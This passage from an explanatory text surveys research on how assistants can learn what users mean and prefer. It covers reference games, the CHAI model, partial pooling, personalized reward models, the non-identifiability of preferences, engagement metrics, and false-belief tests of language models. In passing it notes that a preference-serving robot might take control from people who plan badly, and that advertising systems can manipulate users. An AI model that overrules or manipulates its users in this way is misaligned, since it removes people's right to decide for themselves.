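Schuster and Degen conclude that people update both their thresholds for a speaker's words and their beliefs about which words the speaker likes. They rely mainly on a measure that isn't in the table, the probability of the full set of ratings under each model, which favours updating both by odds of more than 10¹⁰⁰ to 1. Those odds are inflated because the calculation draws ten simulated utterances from every rating and counts them as separate observations. By the measure in the table, updating thresholds alone does better in one experiment, about equally well in another and worse in the third. There is therefore good evidence that people learn what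 a speaker means by a word, but weaker evidence that they also learn which words the speaker likes.

The model also leaves out other reasons for choosing words. An adult might say "probably" to encourage a child, and a user who writes "maybe trim this a little" might be politely asking for a large cut. A system that took such phrases literally would learn the wrong threshold.

### Telling speakers apart

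An assistant with many users has to keep their habits separate. In *Speaker-specific adaptation to variable use of uncertainty expressions*, Schuster and Degen (2019) showed 104 people a cautious speaker and a confident speaker, one after the other. Participants formed different expectations of the two, but the effect was much smaller than with a single speaker (0.49 against 1.26, in units of the spread between participants).

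Listeners may have mixed up who had said what, but a programming mistake provided some evidence against this. The mistake made both speakers behave identically in one run of the experiment, and the effect rose to 1.68. Confusing two identical speakers would do no harm, but it wouldn't make people learn more than they do from one speaker. Schuster and Degen suggest that listeners also learn how people in this situation talk in general. Two speakers strengthen that general expectation when they agree and cancel out each other's effect on it when they disagree. This fits the data, though the faulty run also included a few extra videos, and comparisons between separate experiments are never very secure.

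Schuster, Mayn and Demberg (2023) found that memory does matter. In *Working memory updating modulates adaptation to speaker-specific use of uncertainty expressions*, they reanalysed the two-speaker data for each participant. Most participants had nearly the same expectations of both speakers, and a smaller group who had learned how each speaker used the words accounted for much of the average effect. The researchers then ran a new experiment with four additional tests. The only one that predicted who would tell the speakers apart was a memory task in which people follow several categories of words and recall the latest word in each. They got the same result in a preregistered repeat with 91 people. People's expectations of both speakers also leaned towards whichever speaker they had heard last.

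Scores on a theory-of-mind test made no detectable difference. However, people taking that test name emotions from photographs of eyes, which is quite different from working out what a stranger means by "probably", so the result is weak evidence about whether theory of mind is involved. The memory result is more useful for designing assistants. Software can keep a separate record for each user and never confuse them, unless several people share an account.

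### Names that two people invent

So far only the listener has adjusted, but in conversation both people do, and psychologists have studied this since the 1960s with *repeated reference games*. Two people see the same set of odd pictures, often tangrams (figures made from simple geometric shapes). One of them, the speaker, knows which picture is the target and describes it so that the other can pick it out. They go through the same pictures several times.

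A speaker might first describe a figure as "the upside-down martini glass in a wire stand" and, within three to six rounds, call it just "martini". A newcomer who hears only the late rounds often can't tell which figure the speaker means. In a 1992 experiment, Wilkes-Gibbs and Clark replaced the listener after six rounds. Speakers went back to long descriptions, then shortened them again with the new partner.

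Speakers shorten their repeated descriptions when they have evidence that the listener has understood; practice alone is not enough. People who repeatedly describe the same figures for an imaginary future listener don't shorten their descriptions, and sometimes lengthen them. Speakers who learn that their listener keeps choosing wrongly also keep their descriptions long.

An assistant has many chances to learn how a user uses words. A user who begins with "the spreadsheet of late invoices that accounts sent on Monday" would like to call it "the Monday sheet" by the afternoon. The assistant needs to understand the short name, use it consistently, and not expect anyone else to know it.

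### The CHAI model

Hawkins, Franke and colleagues (2021), in *From partners to populations*, explain these patterns with a model called CHAI, for Continual Hierarchical Adaptation through Inference. It extends the rational speech act framework by making the dictionary itself uncertain. Let φ be one possible dictionary, a complete list of which words apply to which objects. For a target object *o* and an utterance *u*:

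L₀(o | u, φ) ∝ 1 if u applies to o in φ, and 0 otherwise

U(u, o, φ) = (1 − w) × log L₀(o | u, φ) − w × cost(u)

S₁(u | o, φ) ∝ exp(α × U(u, o, φ))

U is the usefulness of an utterance. It rises with the chance that a literal listener would pick the right object and falls with the length of the utterance, and *w* sets how much length counts. Since nobody knows exactly which dictionary their partner *k* uses, each side averages over the possibilities, weighted by how probable they currently seem:

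Speaker: S(u | o) ∝ exp(α × average of U(u, o, φₖ))

Listener: L(o | u) ∝ exp(α × average of log S₁(u | o, φₖ))

After every round, both see which object was the target and which one the listener chose. They use this to update their beliefs about the partner's dictionary, and about Θ, which describes how dictionaries are distributed in the whole population:

P(φₖ, Θ | Dₖ) ∝ P(Dₖ | φₖ) × P(φₖ | Θ) × P(Θ)

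Dₖ is the interaction history with partner *k*. The middle term on the right makes a partner's dictionary likely to resemble other people's. The last term is the prior over populations, which also changes with experience, so what a speaker learns from one partner affects how she approaches the next.

The equations imply that speakers shorten their descriptions after successful rounds. In a simple case with two objects and two words, each word has a 55% chance of meaning the target to the listener and a 45% chance of meaning the other object. One word alone misleads the listener 45% of the time, while both together do so only 20% of the time. In half of cases the two words contradict each other and the listener has to guess, which is better than being confidently wrong. If a misled listener has a 1% chance of choosing correctly, the average of log L₀ is −2.07 for one word and −1.28 for two.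 With *w* at 0.24, the value in Hawkins and colleagues' simulation, the improvement adds 0.61 to the speaker's utility and the extra word subtracts 0.24, so the speaker uses both. Once successful rounds have raised the 55% to 95%, the second word adds only 0.12, which is less than the 0.24 it subtracts, so the speaker drops it.

### Testing CHAI with changing partners

CHAI's more distinctive predictions concern what happens when the partner changes. The speaker should return to a long description for the second partner, because the first partner's habits may be peculiar to that person, but should start with shorter descriptions as more partners turn out to use the same names. Under what statisticians call *complete pooling*, the speaker would instead keep one dictionary for everybody, update it after each conversation, and so use "martini" with a stranger. Under *no pooling*, the speaker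 would keep a separate dictionary for each person and start from nothing every time.

Hawkins and colleagues tested this with 92 people in 23 groups of four. Each person played 16 rounds with each of the other three members in turn, always with the same four tangrams. With the same partner, descriptions of the tangrams got shorter by roughly a sixth from one pass through the pictures to the next. When the partner changed, they became about 50% longer. But the first descriptions for each new partner were nearly a fifth shorter than the first ones for the previous partner. Only the partial pooling model predicted all three effects.

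People were evidently carrying specific words from one partner to the next. As the game went on, members of the same group became more likely to use the same names even when they were not playing together, while different groups settled on different names. This suggests that the shorter openings reflected some learning about the population, not just improvement with practice.

A second experiment tested whether the words people settle on depend on what they need to distinguish. Hawkins and colleagues recruited 278 people and gave each pair 16 invented words, such as "niwa", to refer to eight coloured or patterned shapes. Some pairs always had to distinguish close variants, such as two shades of blue square, while others never did. The first group settled on a separate word for almost every shape and used an average of 8.3 different words per pass, compared with 5.5 in the second group. In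 a test afterwards, people in the second group reported an average of 2.3 words that each covered two shapes, compared with 0.04 in the first.

A user's word reflects the distinctions they needed to make when they used it. If Ana has only ever had one report open and calls it "the report", she may later use the same phrase for a different file. People can also keep using a specific word after they no longer need it. In a 1996 experiment by Brennan and Clark, people who had to tell several shoes apart started saying "pennyloafer", and many continued to do so when only one shoe was left and "shoe" would have been enough.

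CHAI reproduces these patterns only in outline. Its simulated speakers had at most eight words, fewer than the human pairs had, because the calculation becomes unmanageable as the number of possible dictionaries grows. The simulated speakers also agreed on names faster than people did when the task required fine distinctions. Hawkins and colleagues say the full calculation is intractable for ordinary language. They point to approximations in which a neural network starts from settings that suit people in general and adjusts them slightly for each partner.

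### Partial pooling for the word "short"

A much smaller model keeps the central idea and needs only arithmetic. Suppose that people who ask for a "short" summary want 120 words on average. Their usual preferences vary with a standard deviation of 40 words between people, and each person's preference varies from one request to the next with a standard deviation of 60. Ben has asked for a short summary four times, and the versions he finally accepted averaged 60 words. The problem is to estimate what length Ben usually means by "short".

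His own average is informative but unreliable, since four requests could all have happened to be for brief texts. *Partial pooling* combines it with the population average, giving each a weight that depends on how much it can be trusted:

weight on Ben's data = 40² / (40² + 60²/4) = 1600 / (1600 + 900) = 0.64

estimate = 0.64 × 60 + 0.36 × 120 ≈ 82 words

The estimate is uncertain by about 24 words either way. The next table shows how it would develop if Ben's requests kept averaging 60.

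| Requests so far | Weight on Ben's data | Estimate (words) | Typical error: partial pooling | Typical error: Ben's data only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 120 | 40 | no estimate |
| 1 | 0.31 | 102 | 33 | 60 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 82 | 24 | 30 |
| 20 | 0.90 | 66 | 13 | 13 |

A system that ignores Ben's history and always writes 120 words has a typical error of 40. After one request, a system that uses only his data does worse, with a typical error of 60. Partial pooling does better than both, and its advantage is greatest when the history is short.

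The model uses the same three numbers (120, 40 and 60) for all users and stores only two more for each user, a count of requests and their average. The system can update both after each request and discard the text. This takes much less storage than a written profile, but the saving shrinks because "detailed", "soon" and "formal" each need their own numbers. Somebody also has to find a scale for measuring "formal".

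The system starts a new user at 120 words, its best guess when it knows nothing about them, and the first correction moves the estimate almost a third of the way to the corrected length. The system also has to learn the numbers shared across users. One of these, the spread between people, determines how fast it should personalise. If people differed by only 10 words, Ben's four requests would get a weight of 0.10 and the estimate would be 114. If they differed by 120, the weight would be 0.94 and the estimate 64.

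Experience with some users changes the starting point for others. *Generalizing meanings from partners to populations* (Hawkins, Goodman and colleagues, 2020) sets out an earlier version of the model, which assumes as much uncertainty about the population's average as there is variation between partners. Under this assumption, a speaker who learns exactly how far her first partner departs from what she expected should expect half that departure from a stranger. If a second partner departs equally far, she should expect two thirds of it, and after a third such partner, three quarters.

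Habits change, so CHAI also discounts old evidence. In most of its simulations, each round counted 0.8 times as much as the one after it. At that rate, even an endless history counts only as much as five new observations, and the weight on Ben's own data could never exceed 0.69. A slower discount would give his data more weight, but the system would also keep relying for longer on habits he has dropped.

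The arithmetic assumes that most people are near the average. If half of users meant 40 words by "short" and the other half meant 200, the average would still be 120, and a new user would get a length nobody wanted. Hawkins and colleagues note that the model can be given another layer for groups of people with different conventions. If the system doesn't know which group a new user belongs to, it would do better to ask what they mean.

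### Whether language models form conventions

*Talk Less, Interact Better* (Hua and Artzi, 2024) found that the language models of the time had not picked up the human habit of shortening messages as a conversation goes on, despite learning from a vast amount of human conversation. Five models played reference games with four similar images over six rounds. Some did well as listeners, and GPT-4 improved over the game almost as people do. As speakers, none became more efficient without being prompted to. GPT-4, Gemini and Claude wrote longer messages as the game went on and kept introducing new words, while the two open models, IDEFICS and LLaVA, mostly repeated themselves.

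The three stronger models shortened their messages when told to, but they still changed their wording from round to round, so the listener had to interpret a new description each time. Only a detailed, game-specific instruction to reuse words from earlier messages, and to stop changing a name once it could get no shorter, produced something like human behaviour.

Training has since worked better than prompting. In *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation*, Hua, Wang and Artzi (2025) collected examples from 2,000 television scripts in which characters mention something at length and later more briefly. They trained models to prefer the full version for a first mention and the brief version for a later one. Without the first-mention examples, a model might use shorthand that the listener has never heard. The models also learned to produce a special marker before a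 repeated mention. The trained models then played a word-guessing version of the reference game that had not been part of their training. They shortened their messages by up to 26% over the game, while the listener became more accurate.

*Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication* (2025) describes a training method closer to the speaker equation in CHAI. Models play simulated games with each other, and the training rewards messages that are successful and short. In games with tangrams, the trained speaker's messages became 29% shorter while its success rose by 27%. When the training rewarded only success, success still rose but messages grew 7% longer. This fits the theory, in which a speaker has no reason to drop a redundant word if extra words carry no penalty. It may also help explain why the untrained models are long-winded, if their training rewarded good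 answers without penalizing length.

Shorter messages don't show that a model has learned anything about its partner. The television examples teach a model to shorten references to anything already mentioned in the conversation, without a separate signal of whether the listener understood. A person shortens them because the partner has understood, and returns to the longer wording with someone new. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (2026) reports that AI agents playing reference games with images can succeed without forming partner-specific agreements.

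Pairs of models have also done poorly on a simpler measure. *TRACE* (2026) cites a 2025 experiment by Zhao and Conwell in which human pairs improved from 78% to 96% accuracy over six rounds of a tangram game, while pairs of AI models developed no comparable conventions. The five models tested, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, date from 2024 and 2025, so the result may not hold for current models.

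An assistant has to adjust its wording when the listener changes. After a week of work, Ana and her assistant may both say "the Monday sheet". If she then asks it to write to a client about the late invoices, the letter has to go back to the long description, because the client hasn't learned the short name.

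## What a user's choices reveal about preferences, and what they leave undecided

People often can't say what they like in an answer, but they can usually pick the better of two. Each pick is a small piece of evidence about their preferences, and after a dozen or so picks a system can summarize those preferences in a few numbers.

### Weights for brevity and warmth

Suppose a system scores every answer for brevity and warmth. A short answer gets 3 for brevity and 1 for warmth, and a longer one gets 1 and 2. Each user has one weight for brevity and another for warmth. An answer's *reward*, meaning how much the user values it, is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by the user's weight for it. If Ben's weights are 1.5 for brevity and 1 for warmth, the short answer is worth 5.5 to him and the longer one 3.5. Ana's weights are 0.5 and 2, so the same answers are worth 3.5 and 4.5 to her.

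The usual formula for turning rewards into choices is the Bradley–Terry model of 1952, a version of noisy rationality for picking between two things:

P(picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(reward of A − reward of B)))

The difference is 2 for Ben, so he picks the short answer 88% of the time. For Ana, the difference is −1, so she picks the short answer 27% of the time. The system learns the weights by looking for the ones that make the user's actual picks most probable.

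Showing Ben the same pair repeatedly would not determine his weights. His difference of 2 is twice his brevity weight minus his warmth weight, and brevity and warmth weights of 1 and 0, or 2 and 2, would also give 2. A second pair of answers, equally short but one point apart in warmth, separates these possibilities. Someone with a warmth weight of 0 picks the warmer answer half the time, Ben picks it 73% of the time, and someone with a warmth weight of 2 picks it 88% of the time. The system therefore learns faster if it chooses pairs that distinguish between the remaining possibilities.

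AI companies train assistants with reward models, but they usually fit one model to everybody's choices. If half of users prefer detailed answers and half prefer short ones, that model learns that length hardly matters, which is wrong for all of them. *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning* (Poddar, Wan and colleagues, 2024) gives the reward model an extra input, a list of numbers that represents the user. One neural network takes a few of the user's choices and produces the list, along with an estimate of its own uncertainty. Another uses the list to score new answers. The two networks train together to predict the same user's other choices, so nobody has to decide in advance what the numbers mean.

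Poddar and colleagues tested this on simulated users, some of whom cared only about how helpful an answer was and others only about how honest it was. Given a few of a user's choices, in a set-up they compare to a survey of two to eight questions, the method predicted new choices correctly 74.75% of the time. A standard reward model was correct 49.84% of the time. With four types of user, the figures were 61.49% and 53.48%. The standard model could not have done well in the two-type test, because Poddar and colleagues had removed the pairs of answers on which the users agreed, so a model that can't tell two users apart must get one of them wrong on every remaining pair.

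### Learning the features as well

Somebody still has to decide which features matter, unless the system can learn those too. Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, present a method for this called PReF. It starts from a large table with a row for each user and a column for each pair of answers. A cell contains 1 if the user picked the first answer and 0 if they picked the second. If people's tastes differ in only a few ways, two much smaller tables can nearly reproduce the large one:

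probability of each choice = σ(user weights × feature scores)

Here σ is the Bradley–Terry formula above. A neural network learns to compute the feature scores from the text, so it can also score answers that nobody has rated.

This splits the table into two factors, which is why it's called "reward factorization", but the split isn't unique. Doubling every score and halving every weight leaves the predictions unchanged, and so does blending the features into new combinations and adjusting the weights to match. A single learned weight therefore has no fixed meaning, although GPT-4 could give sensible labels to the main directions in the scores, such as "Informal vs. Formal". Training was also unstable until Shenfeld and colleagues penalized large weights and started from a standard matrix decomposition.

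For a new user, the system keeps the features fixed and fits only the weights (eight in one experiment, six in another). It asks 10 to 20 questions, each time choosing the pair for which the user's answer is most uncertain under its current estimate. Fifteen questions chosen this way worked as well as more than 40 random ones. A separate reward model trained only on one person's choices needed over 500.

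The features came from 84 users simulated by GPT-4o, each with two traits such as "concise" and "humorous". The table compares PReF on this data with variational preference learning and PAL, a method that represents a user as a point and assumes they prefer answers close to it. A score of 50 would mean the user's answers had not helped.

| Method | After 5 answers | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
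| PReF | 77 | 83 | 85 |
| Variational preference learning | 78 | 80 | 80 |
| PAL | 56 | 59 | 61 |

Variational preference learning was as good as PReF at first but stopped improving after ten answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues also recruited 28 volunteers, all graduate students or postdoctoral researchers at Harvard and MIT with science or engineering backgrounds. Each volunteer chose between two answers to each of 30 prompts. The first 15 choices set the weights. In the other 15, one answer came straight from GPT-4o and the other was a revision of it selected to suit those weights. Volunteers preferred the personalized answer 67% of the time, with a 95% confidence interval of 57.4% to 76.6%. Some preferred it almost every time, while others were close to indifferent, perhaps because the simulated traits didn't include what they cared about.

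This is a good result for 15 clicks, but nobody in the study saw answers selected to suit somebody else, so some of the 67% may reflect a general liking for the revised answers. This is plausible because, in the larger experiment by Kirk and colleagues, a model trained on everyone's pooled ratings did almost as well as the individualized one.

### Why real users are harder to predict

*SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested the older methods on the recorded choices of 854 real people. Variational preference learning predicted these choices correctly 55–58% of the time and PAL 54–61%, where guessing would score 50%. The test was made hard on purpose by keeping only pairs on which five automated judges tended to disagree. But *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) also reports modest scores, 58–67% for variational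 preference learning and about 50% for PAL. Even the best general-purpose model it tested, Gemini-3-Flash, scored below 76% in every subject area.

One reason is that real users supply little data, often only 5 to 15 pairs per person, according to Ryan and colleagues. They also describe a problem of *preference attribution*, which is that a system sees what a user chose but not why. Ben may have chosen an answer because it was short, because its first sentence answered his question, or because the other one contained a mistake. This problem hardly arises with simulated users who have two traits, because they have so few possible reasons for a choice. Ryan and colleagues have a language model propose reasons for a user's choices and keep the ones that help predict choices it hasn't seen. This raised the accuracy of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model from 57% to 62% on one of their two datasets.

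With so few choices, the system also needs a measure of how reliable its estimate is. Suppose one user picks the shorter answer in all five pairs and another picks it in three. PReF gives each of them a single set of weights, which doesn't show that one was more consistent. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) instead estimate a range for each user's weights and let more informative choices count for more. They also use patterns shared across users, and report better predictions than PReF on three datasets.

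PReF penalizes large weights, which pulls every new user's weights towards zero, as if they had no preferences. The partial pooling used for the word "short" shares patterns between users, so it pulls a new user towards the average person instead. The difference is small among the simulated users, because every trait is as common as its opposite and so the average is close to zero. Real people share many tastes, so the average is a better starting point for them.

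### Any preference can explain any behaviour

All these methods assume that people tend to pick what they prefer. Without this assumption, even unlimited data would not settle what they want. Take Ben, who picks the shorter answer 88% of the time, and multiply the difference in reward by his *rationality*, the β of the food-truck model. At least three explanations fit him exactly:

| Reward of short minus long | Rationality | Product | Picks the short answer | What he wants |
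|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 88% | Short answers, strongly |
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 88% | Short answers, mildly, and he chooses carefully |
| −2 | −1 | 2 | 88% | Long answers, but he tends to pick the wrong one |

The first two differ only in strength, and an assistant would give Ben short answers either way. If the third is true, it should give him long answers. No number of further choices of this kind can rule out the third, because all three predict the same choices.

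Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a general version of this. They describe a person by a reward, which is what the person wants, and a *planner*, which is everything that turns wants into actions, including beliefs, habits and biases. Behaviour is the product of both:

behaviour = planner(reward)

Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, there is a planner that produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof is a single step, since a planner that produces the behaviour whatever the reward is will also produce it for that one.

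Observing someone for longer or in more situations doesn't solve this identifiability problem, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation. Armstrong and Mindermann connect this problem to David Hume's argument that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without an extra assumption.

An assistant that doesn't know the reward can't guarantee low *regret*, which is how much worse the user fares than under the best thing the assistant could have done. For example, Ben might want short answers, or he might want long ones just as strongly. If the assistant tosses a coin each time, its expected regret is half the maximum whichever he wants, and no other strategy guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann take the general form of this result from earlier work by Everitt and colleagues.

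### Why preferring simple explanations doesn't help

Scientists often face several theories that fit the same data, and Occam's razor tells them to prefer the simplest. It is natural to hope that this would remove the silly explanations of Ben. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest computer program that produces something. They then construct three "degenerate" pairs of planner and reward that fit any behaviour and are about as simple as an explanation can be:

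| Reward | Planner | What it would mean to serve this user |
|---|---|---|
| 0 for everything | Produces the observed behaviour regardless of reward | Anything will do, because the user wants nothing |
| 1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Change nothing, because the user never makes a mistake |
| −1 for whatever the user does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | Stop the user, because everything they do is wrong |

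The argument that these are simple has two steps. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to reproduce the behaviour, since applying the planner to the reward does exactly that. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. And a program that produces the behaviour needs only a few extra lines to become one of the degenerate pairs. Writing K for complexity and *c* for the length of those few lines:

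K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(behaviour) + c ≤ K(any fitting pair) + 2c

Any sensible explanation also has an opposite that fits the same behaviour. Reversing the reward, and having the planner reverse it back before using it, leaves the behaviour unchanged. The two reversals add hardly any length, so the explanation that Ben likes short answers is about as simple as the explanation that he likes long ones. Armstrong and Mindermann show that counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't solve the problem. Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward doesn't either, because each degenerate pair already has one trivial part.

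They conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is more complex than the degenerate ones, and they give three reasons. First, a full account of someone's planner has to include the size of all their biases. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Second, people disagree about what counts as rational, across cultures and even with their own earlier judgments, so a sensible explanation contains choices that the behaviour doesn't determine. Third, philosophers and economists have looked for a simple recipe for a very long time without finding one. If the conjecture is right, favouring simpler explanations counts heavily against the sensible one. The usual simplicity prior halves an explanation's probability for every extra bit of length, so an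 explanation 100 bits longer than a degenerate one would start at odds of about 10³⁰ to 1 against.

These reasons are weaker than the theorem. They show that the sensible explanation is complex, but human behaviour is complex too, and they don't show that there is a shorter way to produce it. If the brain represents goals and plans towards them, the shortest program for a person's behaviour might do the same. The degenerate pairs would then be slightly longer, because each consists of that program plus a wrapper. Physicists also rely on simplicity, even though one could invent degenerate theories in physics, such as a law that lists everything that ever happens.

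It is harder to rule out that Ben prefers the opposite of what he chooses. Suppose the shortest program for Ben's choices computes a number for each answer and picks the answer with the lowest number. The number could measure how much he dislikes each answer, or how much he likes it, in which case he is choosing against his own preferences. The program is the same length under both descriptions, so an observer can't use its length to tell which is right. The difference doesn't affect predictions of Ben's next choice, but it matters when an assistant is trying to help him. *preferences as an instinctive stance*, a later post on the AI Alignment Forum, similarly says that the point of attributing preferences to people is to satisfy those preferences, not to predict people better.

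Knowing how a person reaches a decision might help an observer infer what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice, who calls Bob's bet at poker. She may want the money and think she has the better hand, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and think he has the better hand. She would call in either case. If an observer could read her decision procedure, and it estimated her chances from the cards and called when they were good, she would seem to want the money. But the observer can infer this only by knowing that the part labelled "chance of winning" really represents that chance.

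### Allowing for ignorance and temptation

Armstrong and Mindermann write that their result is "no reason for despair". Inferring preferences requires *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as a mistake that observation alone can't supply. People must share many of these, since they often agree about what someone else wants. For Ben, the single assumption that his rationality is positive is enough to conclude that he likes short answers.

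A year before the theorem, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) used assumptions of this kind in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* to extend inverse planning to people who hold false beliefs and give in to temptation. They modeled temptation with *hyperbolic discounting*, which divides the value of something *d* days away by 1 + *kd*. If *k* is 1, $100 now is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If the choice is between $100 in 30 days and $110 in 31, the values are 3.23 and 3.44, so the person plans to wait for the $110. On the thirtieth day they change their mind and take the $100, because the choice is now between $100 today and $110 tomorrow.

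In their example, someone walks through a neighbourhood with a vegetarian café and two branches of a doughnut shop. A *naive* walker takes the shortest route to the café, not foreseeing that he will change his mind and go into a doughnut shop on the way. A *sophisticated* walker foresees this and takes a longer route that avoids the shop. The model applies Bayes' rule to combinations of walker type, preferences, beliefs and amount of random error.

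Evans and colleagues' model, which accounts for temptation, can conclude that a person prefers the option they choose less often. In one test, a walker ate doughnuts twice and took a detour to a café once. A model without temptation infers that he prefers doughnuts and has to treat the detour as a random error. Their model gives a probability of 0.59 that he prefers the café, because someone who didn't prefer it would have no reason to avoid the doughnut shop.

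Evans and colleagues checked this against human judgment. Of 50 people who saw the same three walks, 54% thought the walker preferred the café, but with a margin of error of 7 points, that could easily be an even split. Another experiment provides stronger evidence. In it, 120 people who knew that the walker was well informed and had gone to the café before rated temptation as the best explanation for both the lapse and the detour. Other people, who wrote their own explanations without this background, more often mentioned false beliefs or plain preferences. For example, the walker on the long route might have hoped to eat at a noodle shop that turned out to be closed.

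The method works because it excludes most of the planners that the theorem allows. It assumes that people choose somewhere between randomly and perfectly but never prefer the worse option, which rules out the mirror image. It also assumes that the walker's plan is what he really wants and that the doughnut is a lapse. Many people would agree, but we can't tell from the walk alone, and somebody else might say that he enjoys being spontaneous.

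Even a correct model of temptation may not be enough to infer a user's preferences. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) proves that in some environments, a hyperbolic discounter's behaviour leaves the reward too ambiguous to determine what they would do if their preferences were consistent over time, which is often what a helper would like to know. The model may also be wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) derive exact conditions for how far real behaviour can depart from each standard model before the inferred reward becomes faulty.

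A system that attributes mistakes to its users has more grounds for overruling them. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that a robot serving people's preferences as well as possible would take control from anyone who planned badly, unless its designers also gave weight to people's right to decide for themselves.

### When clicks conflict with considered wishes

Online platforms can misjudge what users want because they learn it mainly from what users do. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare platforms to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of crisps. The host might refill the bowl, although the guest would rather have it taken away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably be right.

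In their model, a user has a considered self, who decides whether to visit the platform, and an impulsive self, who sometimes moves on to the next item before the considered self can object. Each item is worth *v* on average to the considered self, and the time it takes could have produced *W* elsewhere. After each item, there is a probability *q* that the user still gets something out of the session. There is also a probability *p* that an item triggers the impulse to see one more, which Kleinberg and colleagues call "moreishness". As long as the user visits at all, the averages are:

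items viewed = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

benefit to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The first term in each line covers the part of the session that the user wanted, and the second covers the part after they would have liked to stop. Suppose *v* is 2 and *W* is 1, and a platform tries two changes:

| Version | q | p | Items viewed | Items wanted | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
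| More lasting interest | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.83 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

Both changes double the length of the session, but one doubles the user's benefit and the other removes it. A platform that sees only session lengths can't tell them apart, even if it wants to help the user. If it makes the version with no benefit slightly more moreish, the user will stop visiting. Engagement therefore climbs steadily as moreishness increases, then drops to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when moreishness is the only thing a platform can change, the setting with the most engagement always leaves the user with no benefit.

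Engagement can mislead even when users aren't acting on impulse. It can rise because content takes longer to give people what they came for, as when an instructional series replaces a single short video. An assistant that spreads a solution over ten messages would look popular for the same reason.

The model is theoretical, with no data from a real platform, and it makes another normative assumption, that the considered self is the one whose wishes count. It still leads to practical advice. A platform can survey users after sessions of different lengths, or ask how much time they had wanted to spend. In the table, the answer would be 10 items for one change and 5 for the other, which is enough to distinguish the two changes. Because platforms get far fewer survey answers than clicks, Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using surveys to find out where clicks are a trustworthy guide.

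### What an assistant can learn by asking

The theorem matters little for most of what an assistant does. Its designers don't need to seriously consider that Ben wants long answers but perversely picks short ones. The formula in PReF rules this out by assuming that a higher reward makes a choice more likely, which is nearly always right.

A milder version of the problem is common, however. Ben might pick short answers because he likes them, or because he usually reads them in the five minutes before a meeting and would like the full version when he has time. Suppose the two explanations are equally probable at first, and both predict that he picks the short answer 88% of the time. As with the student's repeated Korean lunches, more of the same choices won't show which explanation is right, but the assistant can ask him. If he is 80% likely to say "I'd like more detail when I'm not in a hurry"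 under the second explanation and 10% likely under the first, that reply raises the probability of the second from 0.5 to 0.89.

The theorem also applies to asking, because a reply is behaviour too. The 80% and 10% rest on the assumption that Ben is sincere and knows what he wants. That assumption is safe for a question about the length of an answer, but less safe when people wish they had better habits or have never thought about the question. Kirk and colleagues found that what people use can also conflict with what they say they prefer. The theorem doesn't determine which of the two to believe, so an assistant will sometimes need to tell the user about the conflict and let them decide.

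Questions also take up the user's time, so an assistant should save them for cases where the possible explanations call for different actions. It has no reason to ask whether Ben prefers short answers strongly or mildly if he will get a short answer either way. But it has a reason to ask before cancelling his subscription to a newspaper he never opens, because he may have lost interest or he may be paying to support the paper.

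An assistant also influences the choices it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then conclude that they like it. Something similar can happen without manipulation. If an assistant decides that Ben likes short answers and stops showing him long ones, he can no longer pick a long one, and his record will seem to confirm the decision. Offering him a longer version occasionally would let him correct it.

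## Testing whether language models track what a user believes and prefers

To decide whether to ask Ben a question or give him a longer version, an assistant needs some idea of what he already thinks. Most assistants have no separate component for this and rely on a general language model. Since 2023, researchers have studied whether such models keep track of people's beliefs and preferences, starting with tests designed for children.

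### The dispute over false-belief tests

In early 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski gave language models written versions of the false-belief test. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn with "chocolate" on the label. GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model from 2022, gave "chocolate" a 99% probability as the completion of a sentence about what Sam believes is in the bag. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) reports that the model's accuracy on such tasks was 93%, comparable to a nine-year-old's. Kosinski argued that psychologists must either accept that these models have a theory of mind or rethink the tests, and he favoured the first.

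Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, soon showed that small changes to the stories reversed the results. GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a 95% probability when the bag was transparent, 98% when Sam couldn't read, and 87% when Sam had filled the bag and written the label herself. In another story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is out. GPT-3.5 correctly answered that John thinks the cat is in the basket, but it gave the same answer for Mark, who had moved the cat. Ullman compares this to a machine that gets 100 simple multiplications right but fails on 213 × 261, and so hasn't learned to multiply even though its average is over 99%.

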